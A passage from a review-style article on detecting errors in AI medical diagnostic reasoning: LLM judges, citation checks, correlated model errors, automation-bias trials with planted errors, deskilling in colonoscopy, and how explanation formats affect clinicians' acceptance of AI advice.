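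The two smaller judges gave no label for more than half of the steps. On the steps that both labeled, their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.434, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap for GLM-4-32B was also much larger when its prompt didn't include the instruction to ignore tone, at 14.3 points instead of 7.7, so confident wording does influence a judge.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, reports similar results. Agreement between model judges and clinicians ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as checking documentation, but only from 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Agreement among physicians on those harder tasks was 0.57 to 0.73, so part of the shortfall comes from questions on which doctors disagree.

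The kind of disagreement between the judge and experts matters more than the amount. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the judge reached a kappa of 0.649 with medical experts, but it relied on overlap in wording with the reference answer and often missed errors of context. The error in the D-dimer step is also one of context.

A judge can assess reasoning better when it has a reference to compare against. For *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), ten medical experts prepared step-by-step reasoning for every question, and the judge checked the model's reasoning against theirs. This works for a test set, but no such reference exists for a new patient.

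### Checking the claims against sources

Another approach is to check whether a document supports each claim. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a newsletter article by a physician, separates three tasks. The doctor can check that a cited source exists and contains the claim, that the model has read it correctly, and that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. Checking the citation is quick, but checking the conclusion can mean doing the work the model was supposed to save.

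Ashoo points to a study by Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, which found support for only 60 to 65 percent of AI-generated claims. The study did not involve patients. Three OpenAI models (GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5) rated the risk of bias in 97 published clinical trials, meaning the chance that flaws in a trial's design or reporting had distorted its result. For each claim, a search program retrieved the five most relevant passages from the trial report. GPT-5 then judged the claim supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, and quoted the text behind its verdict.

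GPT-5's overall ratings, reduced to two categories, matched those of the human reviewers in every trial, but the check found support for only about 63 percent of those GPT-5 ratings. The distillation audit also found good conclusions with much weaker justification.

An unsupported claim can still be true, however. The search can miss the right passage, and support rates rose when it returned five passages instead of one. Some correct claims have no passage to quote, such as the claim that a report gives no information on a point. GPT-5 also judged its own output, along with that of the two other models. The 60 to 65 percent is best read as the share of claims that this procedure could trace to the text, and it is weak evidence of how often a diagnostic chain misstates a patient's record.

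Setting GPT-5 to reason as little as possible lowered support from 65.5 to 55.9 percent and accuracy from 89.5 to 77.7 percent.

Bad references can also be a sign that an answer is wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on 203 orthopaedic exam questions, of which the model got 44 wrong. References were fabricated or misrepresented in 22 of those 44 answers, and in 7 of 44 correct answers checked for comparison. If those correct answers are typical, a doctor who distrusted every answer with a bad reference would flag about 47 of the 203, including 22 wrong ones. This check would be useful, but it would miss the other 22 wrong answers.

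It would probably stay silent in the embolism case too, because the D-dimer value and the rule would both pass a citation check.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Unlike these audits, the check that Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested took place while doctors were deciding what to do. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial addressing automation bias, which means accepting automated advice without enough scrutiny. The same research group had already run a trial of deliberately wrong advice. In the new trial, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on each case, but the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the advice for three of them.

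The control group saw the advice alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage rating and a colored light for each case. According to the trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, the rating was the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100 percent, and orange in between. GPT-5.1 was rating its own advice, so only two of the three raters were other models.

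Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group scored the answers on the differential diagnosis, the findings for and against it, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is encouraging for such a simple addition, though the interval includes gains too small to matter much.

The trial can't show which cue produced the effect, because everyone in the treatment group got both. The general accuracy figure may have made physicians more skeptical of all the advice, or the lights may have drawn their attention to the cases with bad advice. The difference matters to a hospital deciding what to buy, because a printed accuracy figure costs almost nothing, while the light needs three more model ratings for every recommendation. A trial with two more groups, each seeing only one cue, would separate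 the two effects. The main score also pools cases with good and bad advice, so the 7.6 points don't measure how many more errors the physicians caught.

The light shows a rating for the whole recommendation, and the physician still has to find the faulty step. The planted errors may also have made the raters' job easier than it would be in practice. Neither GPT-5.1 nor the other two models were particularly prone to those mistakes. When a model makes an error on its own, similar models may accept it.

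### When the second model makes the same mistake

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors coincided. This makes a model too lenient when grading weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself.

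More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better on general, non-medical tasks. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

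To see what that does to a second opinion, suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a normal D-dimer is enough to exclude embolism in a given patient. Each is wrong 8 percent of the time. If p is the error rate and ρ the correlation, the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats is

p + ρ(1 − p)

With unrelated errors, ρ is 0 and the second model repeats 8 percent of the first model's 80 errors, or about 6. The other 74 show up as disagreements. With ρ at 0.56, the second model repeats 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or 59.5 percent, of the errors, which is about 48, and only 32 show up as disagreements. In the residual-error arithmetic, the share of errors a checker could catch drops from 92 to 40 percent, although the checker is as accurate as before. The two models would also disagree on another 32 questions where the first was right, so the doctor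 couldn't tell from a disagreement alone which model to believe.

Adding a third model of the same kind doesn't help much. A group of n judges with correlation ρ is equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which gives 1.4 for three judges with a correlation of 0.56. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a majority vote of the three models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with an average of 92 percent for a single model.

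The medical evidence also suggests that different models make the same mistakes, but there is less of it. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult real cases. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. On 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. These are edge cases on which leading models fail, so they exaggerate how often systems would share errors in ordinary practice. Across all verdicts, pairs of systems agreed 74.4 percent of the time, compared with the 66.8 percent expected if their failures were independent. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models that erred on the hardest questions gave identical wrong answers, but that finding is based on only five questions.

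Doctors seem less likely than other models to share a model's mistakes. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, individual physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30 to 38 percent of the cases where a model had left it off its list. Those models missed the diagnosis in at least a third of cases, so a physician working with a stronger model would have less to add. Putting the right diagnosis on one's own list is also easier than defending it after reading a fluent argument for another.

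New evidence can provide some of the same independence. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested whether a model's answers to medical questions could be changed when eight of its answers all agreed. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 agreed answers. When the researchers also added retrieved evidence against the answer to the prompt, 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones.

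### What each kind of check costs

Expert review is the standard for judging the other methods, but it covers the fewest steps. In the main distillation audit, Kimi labeled about 36,000 steps and the clinical expert labeled 150. At a minute a step, an expert would need 600 hours to label all 36,000. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a study of reasoning about medical images, had 600 cases averaging 3.9 steps each. The researchers considered even that too much to check by hand, so one medical student rated 355 steps.

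A common compromise is to have clinicians calibrate a model judge, which then does most of the grading. *AI CONSILIUM* by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used physicians' ratings on 110 published cases to calibrate a judge, which then graded 3,040 reports on 190 other cases. This is a sensible way to compare products or monitor one over time. It protects an individual patient less, because the judge may be wrong about the reasoning in that patient's case and no clinician has looked at it.

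Source checks can also run on every chain, and a doctor can read the quoted passage in seconds. However, they cover only what somebody has written down. The record contains the laboratory value and the guideline contains the rule, but usually neither contains the inference that connects them for this patient. If a hospital can automate the checks on values and citations, it makes sense for clinicians to spend their time checking that inference.

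### Rewarding correct steps in training

Developers can also try to prevent errors in individual steps before a doctor sees them. Training that rewards only the final answer does not penalize a false step that leads to a correct answer. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with process reward models, which score each step to show where the reasoning went wrong. It argues that these scores are unreliable in medicine unless the scorer can draw on authoritative evidence, and it reports training verifiers that use tools.

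*FaithMed* (2026) bases its reward on the stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. A judge grades each step only on the relevant stages. For example, a search earns credit for how well it acquires evidence, and a step that follows a successful search must also appraise and apply what the search found. The method then rewards each step for doing better than other steps the model took in similar situations. Under this scheme, a model that found the D-dimer rule but ignored its condition should lose credit at the "apply" stage, even if the patient turned out to have no clot.

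Training on step-level rewards corrects only the errors that the judge detects. In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, which uses such rewards, GPT-5-mini's grades agreed with the medical student's at a kappa above 0.66, so the two still differed on many steps. A model trained on these grades learns to write what the judge accepts, including any mistakes the judge shares. If the judge marks as correct the claim that a normal D-dimer always excludes embolism, training will reinforce that error while the measured step-error rate falls. A fair test of these methods therefore needs clinicians, or at least a judge that was not used in training, to grade the steps.

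## Whether clinicians notice wrong reasoning

Some false reasoning steps will reach the clinician however carefully the developer trains the model, and the clinician has the last chance to catch them before they affect the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that this arrangement depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

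### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of automated advice, can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as the doctor in the embolism case would do by sending the patient home because the model's output listed a clot as excluded. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because no advice came. If the model's differential diagnosis had left out pulmonary embolism, a doctor who relied on the list might not have thought to scan the patient's lungs.

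Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 19.8 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7 percent when it was correct. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5 and 82.3 percent. Clinicians make such errors with real patients too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

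On errors of omission, Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study was small and its test set contained an unusual number of AI errors. But the readers apparently took the lack of a mark to mean there was nothing to find. Written reasoning could have the same effect when it omits a disease, because the clinician has no false sentence to reread. This is one argument for clinicians to list possible diagnoses before seeing the model's reasoning.

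### A trial with planted errors

In the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, April 2026), Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when written diagnostic advice is wrong. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary medical resources, or both.

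One group had access to ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations, which had no errors. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group then scored the answers on the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the recommended next steps.

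| | Correct advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, physicians given partly wrong advice scored 14.0 percentage points lower on reasoning and 18.3 points lower on the leading diagnosis than physicians given correct advice. The trial doesn't show whether they did worse than they would have without AI, because no group worked without it. As Sánchez points out, it also can't show whether training made a difference, because every participant had been trained. Ashoo nevertheless takes it to show that training made none.

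The averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians who faced planted errors named the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of the other three. That is a large fall from 90.5 percent, but these physicians were far from deferring completely to the advice. If every planted error pointed to a wrong leading diagnosis, a physician who always followed the advice would have been right in at most half of the six cases, and this group was right in three quarters. Some of them may have avoided the errors by not opening the advice.

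The same assumption gives a rough estimate of accuracy when a share p of the advice is wrong:

accuracy = 90.5 − 28.8 × p

With the trial's p of 0.5, the formula reproduces the 76.1 percent accuracy. At MIRA's error rate of 12.2 percent, accuracy would be 87.0 percent, and at an error rate of 5 percent it would be 89.1 percent. The AI would be a net benefit if physicians working alone scored below these figures, but the trial has no such score. The formula also assumes that physicians stay equally alert as errors become rarer. They may well become less alert, because a run of good advice can build trust.

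Another experiment did include the missing comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that 223 healthcare professionals made far more accurate decisions with correct AI advice, but did significantly worse with incorrect advice than at baseline, without any advice. Whether the tool does net harm depends on how often its advice is wrong.

### How much scrutiny the advice deserves

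In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from people also misleads doctors. If a trusted colleague misreads a scan, the treating doctor's diagnosis will probably suffer, and few people would call that a bias toward colleagues. Doctors can fully protect themselves from bad advice only by ignoring all advice, and they would then lose the benefit of good advice. On this view, a fall in scores after bad advice is not enough to show that physicians trusted the AI too much.

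Sánchez describes an experiment that supports the comparison. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

The reply also argues that the right amount of scrutiny depends on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate, and on whether they make different errors. Crossing the two conditions gives four zones. Counting errors shows roughly what checking could achieve in each:

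| | Clinician and AI mostly make the same errors | Clinician and AI mostly make different errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more accurate | The clinician's own judgment catches little, so a useful check needs new evidence | The clinician can catch many errors, but the AI is usually right when they disagree |
| Clinician is more accurate | The advice adds little and may introduce errors | The clinician should lead and use the AI to find what they missed |

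The MIRA comparison, in which the AI made 122 errors and the physicians 219 in every 1,000 cases, illustrates the top row. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 27 cases. The physicians would then be right in 95 of the 122 cases the AI got wrong, but wrong in 192 cases the AI got right. When only one of them was right, it would be the AI about two-thirds of the time. A physician who always knew which diagnosis to trust would make only the 27 shared errors. But if the physicians also made every one of the AI's errors, even a physician with that judgment would make 122 errors.

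Too much suspicion can also do harm. In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarizes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median reasoning score was 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers didn't measure why access helped so little, but one explanation they suggested is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Encouraging doctors to be more skeptical of AI could make that problem worse. Rodman and Zwaan therefore argue in *BMJ Quality & Safety* that evaluations should test whether clinician and model together do better than the clinician alone, as *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* reports.

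This is a strong objection to treating the 14 points as a measure of bias, but it is less reassuring for anyone who relies on the clinician as a safeguard. Accepting the model's advice is usually sensible, but that doesn't help a patient whose doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis. Choosing the right zone also requires knowing how accurate the model is on similar cases and whether its errors resemble the doctor's. A hospital could estimate both from its records, but an individual doctor would have to guess.

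### How many false statements readers catch

A doctor can also reach the right diagnosis without noticing that the advice was wrong. In the embolism case, a doctor who already intended to order a scan might skim the D-dimer sentence and miss its flaw. A September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* measured noticing more directly, by testing whether junior clinicians could identify hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in medical information written by GPT-4o. Ashoo reports that the clinicians caught 15.8 percent of the hallucinations, and that 13 percent of the clinicians caught none. Clinicians overall did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

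If the 15.8 percent detection rate held in practice, readers would miss about 84 of every 100 false statements. However, the study used simulated encounters, and experienced doctors may do better. GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms. Someone who flagged a sixth of all statements at random would catch about as many hallucinations.

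*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), which tested 142 general practice trainees on output from ChatGPT-4o, treats a correct answer with a flawed explanation as a separate type of hallucination. The D-dimer sentence would be of this type for most patients like the woman with the knee replacement.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested even less experienced readers, 111 medical students who had finished foundational coursework but hadn't begun their major clinical rotations. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam, with no explanation, a correct AI-generated explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations often drew a false conclusion from true premises, much like the D-dimer sentence. All the explanations were standardized texts of similar length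 and format, so the trial measured how persuasive they were, not how often any particular model errs.

Solan (2026), in *Study*, gives the results, from which the third row here can be calculated:

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the promoted option | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Share of all answers that matched the promoted option | 20% | 23% | 64% |
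| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Students who read the misleading text chose the wrong answer it supported (the "promoted option") about three times as often as students who read nothing.

The students without explanations got 21 percent right. Guessing among five options would give 20 percent, so the students probably knew too little of the material to check an explanation. Correct explanations barely helped, which is harder to explain, because students who believed what they read should have done much better with them. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option than the misleading ones did. If so, the finding by Teng and colleagues that misinformation does more harm than correct guidance does good may partly reflect how the explanations were written.

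The confidence ratings are worrying in any case. Correct and misleading explanations both raised students' confidence by about half a point. Students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones when the explanations were correct, but not when they were misleading. The misleading explanations thus removed the doubt that might have led students to ask a supervisor. In an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) call this danger the "plausibility trap" and note that an unsupervised exam is an artificial setting.

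### What limits detection

Knowledge helps clinicians notice errors, but it isn't enough. More experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with incorrect AI output. However, the breast-screening readers found 71 percent of the missed cancers when working alone, so they had the skill to detect many that they overlooked when the AI was present.

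Time probably matters too, though none of these experiments isolated its effect. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the planted errors misled many physicians even though they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and access to other resources. A doctor in a busy clinic may have less time than that for the whole visit.

A common suspicion is that fluent wording makes wrong reasoning harder to notice, because it can make a conclusion sound more certain than it is. Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. In the student trial, the most persuasive misleading explanations led 82 percent of students to the promoted option, compared with 18 percent of the control group. For less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42 and 23 percent. Susceptibility therefore varied widely between questions, but wording may not be the reason, because the questions also differed in medical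 content.

The effort of rebuilding the argument may be what most limits clinicians' checking of written diagnostic reasoning. A doctor can check a spot that an AI flags on an image by looking at it, but Sánchez argues that checking a diagnosis presented in prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. The tool then saves little work unless the physician skips part of the check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify.

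In the embolism case, the full check might take only a minute or two, but nothing in the model's sentence prompts the doctor to do it. If clinicians skipped checks only to save effort, we would expect them to check more carefully when a mistake could do more harm. The junior clinicians in the hallucination study didn't catch more errors at higher stakes, but this is weak evidence against the effort explanation because no real patient was at risk.

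Researchers could separate some of these causes with a fairly simple experiment that gives clinicians the same flawed reasoning under a time limit, without one, or with the relevant rule printed beside it. If the printed rule alone greatly improved detection, the main problem would be knowledge. If extra time helped just as much, the main problem would be effort or haste. The traffic light that Qazi and colleagues later tested mainly addresses another difficulty, deciding which cases deserve a closer look.

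### Whether the ability to check survives regular use

A clinician who can catch errors now may lose that ability after years of relying on AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77 percent of US physicians said they worried about losing skills this way. The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for growths that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video in real time.

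Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced one such system, ENDO-AID, in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

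The study wasn't randomized, and the patients seen before and after the AI was introduced differed in some respects. Zhou also points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The doctors may have been more rushed, because they performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the AI was introduced, according to Rosenbluth in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*. The average number of advanced adenomas (the growths of most concern) per examination hardly changed.

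*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such decline. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before using the GI Genius system, while using it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

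| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline in an analysis that adjusted for differences between doctors.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the low end, the detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. The Norwegian study also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimeters, while the Polish study included smaller growths. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, AI mainly helped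 doctors find small adenomas. If reliance on AI weakens the search for the smallest growths, only the Polish count could show it.

The result for less experienced doctors is also hard to interpret. Their first and last phases were about a year and a half apart, and trainees might have improved over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

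Robert Wachter, head of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asked Rosenbluth whether such a loss would matter, since new technology has often made old skills unnecessary without harm. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, answered that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision. Ahmad's point applies especially to diagnostic reasoning. Doctors can do without a skill that a machine reliably replaces, as long as they don't need that skill to check the machine.

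Both colonoscopy studies concern images. Spotting a polyp on video is a different skill from noticing that a written argument has left out a condition. Ong and colleagues describe a study closer to everyday reasoning, in which 372 senior medical students used AI under supervision during 12 months of clinical rotations. Students who used it more later reported greater AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. But the students rated themselves, and their tools were image readers and decision support built into health records. A direct way to test the checking of written reasoning would be to give doctors cases with planted false steps before and after several months of regular AI use, and count how many they caught each time.

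## How explanations and citations change what clinicians accept

If clinicians miss many false statements, an obvious remedy is to show them more, such as the steps behind a diagnosis or its sources. This could raise accuracy by helping them find a bad step and reject a wrong diagnosis, or by making a right diagnosis more convincing. But persuasion does harm whenever the model is wrong, and it's impossible to tell from an overall accuracy score whether clinicians caught errors or were persuaded, so a study has to report separately how they responded to right and wrong advice.

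In a 2023 study on medical images, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Bokov and colleagues report that visual explanations did not remove the effect. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and responded that "the model must know something I don't".

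### A trial of three explanation formats

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared written formats. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases, giving 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses as free text.

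One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, including any mistakes it made. The plain output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential format listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The chain-of-thought format contained step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis.

| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% CI) |
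|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Plain output | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% (first item), 80% (any of five) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The chain-of-thought group also beat the plain-output group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

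### Whether the steps exposed the model's errors

Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning changed its diagnoses as well as how they were presented. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with steps and 15 with plain output, so the chain-of-thought group received slightly better advice, regardless of how they used the reasoning.

A better test is how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, depending on whether the diagnosis and its explanation were correct:

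| Model's diagnosis and explanation | Plain output | Differential (first item) | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the diagnosis almost equally often with and without the steps. If the steps had exposed errors, the radiologists should have followed wrong diagnoses less often when they saw the steps. In the chain-of-thought group, a flawed explanation also did not deter radiologists from accepting a correct diagnosis. They may have noticed the flaw and known that the diagnosis was right anyway, but nothing in the figures suggests that the quality of the steps guided their decisions.

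These percentages can be converted to counts because everyone in a group saw the same cases. The chain-of-thought group followed right advice in 340 of 368 assessments (92.4 percent) and wrong advice in 28 of 92 (30.4 percent). The plain-output group followed right advice in 320 of 360 (88.9 percent) and wrong advice in 34 of 120 (28.3 percent).

Radiologists gave the right answer after right advice in 73.9 percent of all assessments in the chain-of-thought group and 66.7 percent in the plain-output group. This 7.2-point difference accounts for the chain-of-thought group's entire lead. About 4.4 points come from the extra case that GPT-4 got right, and about 2.8 from the radiologists' greater readiness to accept right advice. Right answers given despite wrong advice made up about the same share of all assessments in both groups. The chain-of-thought group reached that share with four wrong-advice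 cases instead of five, which is the only hint in the numbers that it caught errors better.

Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis often failed to find the right one. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the chain-of-thought group must have scored below 80 percent. Of the 64 assessments in which that group rejected wrong advice, fewer than 28 must have ended in the right diagnosis.

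Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of format from the model's accuracy. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the chain-of-thought group still did better than the plain-output group, but greater acceptance of right advice would produce the same result. When the researchers kept only cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the chain-of-thought group scored 94.0 percent and the plain-output group 89.6 percent, and the steps no longer had a significant effect. The researchers note that this restriction removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. Adjusting for decision time and text length also cut the gain over working without AI from 12.2 to 4.6 points.

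These findings all rest on four or five wrong diagnoses per format, from a model released in early 2024. The trial is good evidence that radiologists did better with this step-by-step advice than without AI, but weak evidence that they used the steps to find errors.

The clearest contrast is with the differential format. When its first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, the radiologists followed that diagnosis in 80.0 percent of assessments. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of conditions that aren't on it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong. GPT-4 also got at least three of those seven cases right in the chain-of-thought format. The list may therefore have contained more tempting mistakes, as well as presenting them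 more persuasively.

### The same advice with different displays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is a cleaner experiment because it kept the advice fixed and changed only what accompanied it. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images with advice from the same image classifier, which was right 70 percent of the time. They saw only the advice for 20 images. For the other 60, they also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the classifier, a short text explanation, or both.

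When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Yet they ranked the text version highest on average, and thought the heat map version was less accurate than the text version, although the advice came from the same classifier. Doctors' preferences are therefore a poor guide for a hospital choosing a display.

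Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from the advice. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was mostly true, participants given only a text explanation were about 10 percent more likely to agree with the AI than participants given no explanation. The D-dimer sentence in the embolism case likewise uses accurate figures to support a false conclusion, and a doctor who confirms the figures may become more confident in that conclusion.

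The combination of text and heat map did best when the explanation and the advice matched in quality, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. This is probably because the reader could check the marked region for the finding described in the text.

Explanations can raise experts' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7 percent with explanations, though 20 of them did worse. Expertise also seems to protect against bad explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, language-model explanations increased automation bias in the lay group, while experienced physicians were more resistant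 to wrong advice.

Judging an answer is harder for readers who can't check it independently. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) put high school graduates in that position by giving them difficult science and mathematics problems. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, with 25 participants per display.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
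|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept both correct and incorrect answers. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument but not for the full reasoning, which left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Similarly, the steps in the radiology trial helped people accept right answers but did almost nothing to help them reject wrong ones.

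Presenting arguments on both sides worked best for exposing errors, but the evidence is limited. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent is about seven judgments. The approach is still promising for diagnosis, where a model could add the strongest finding against its own conclusion.

### Citations and the two sides of reliance

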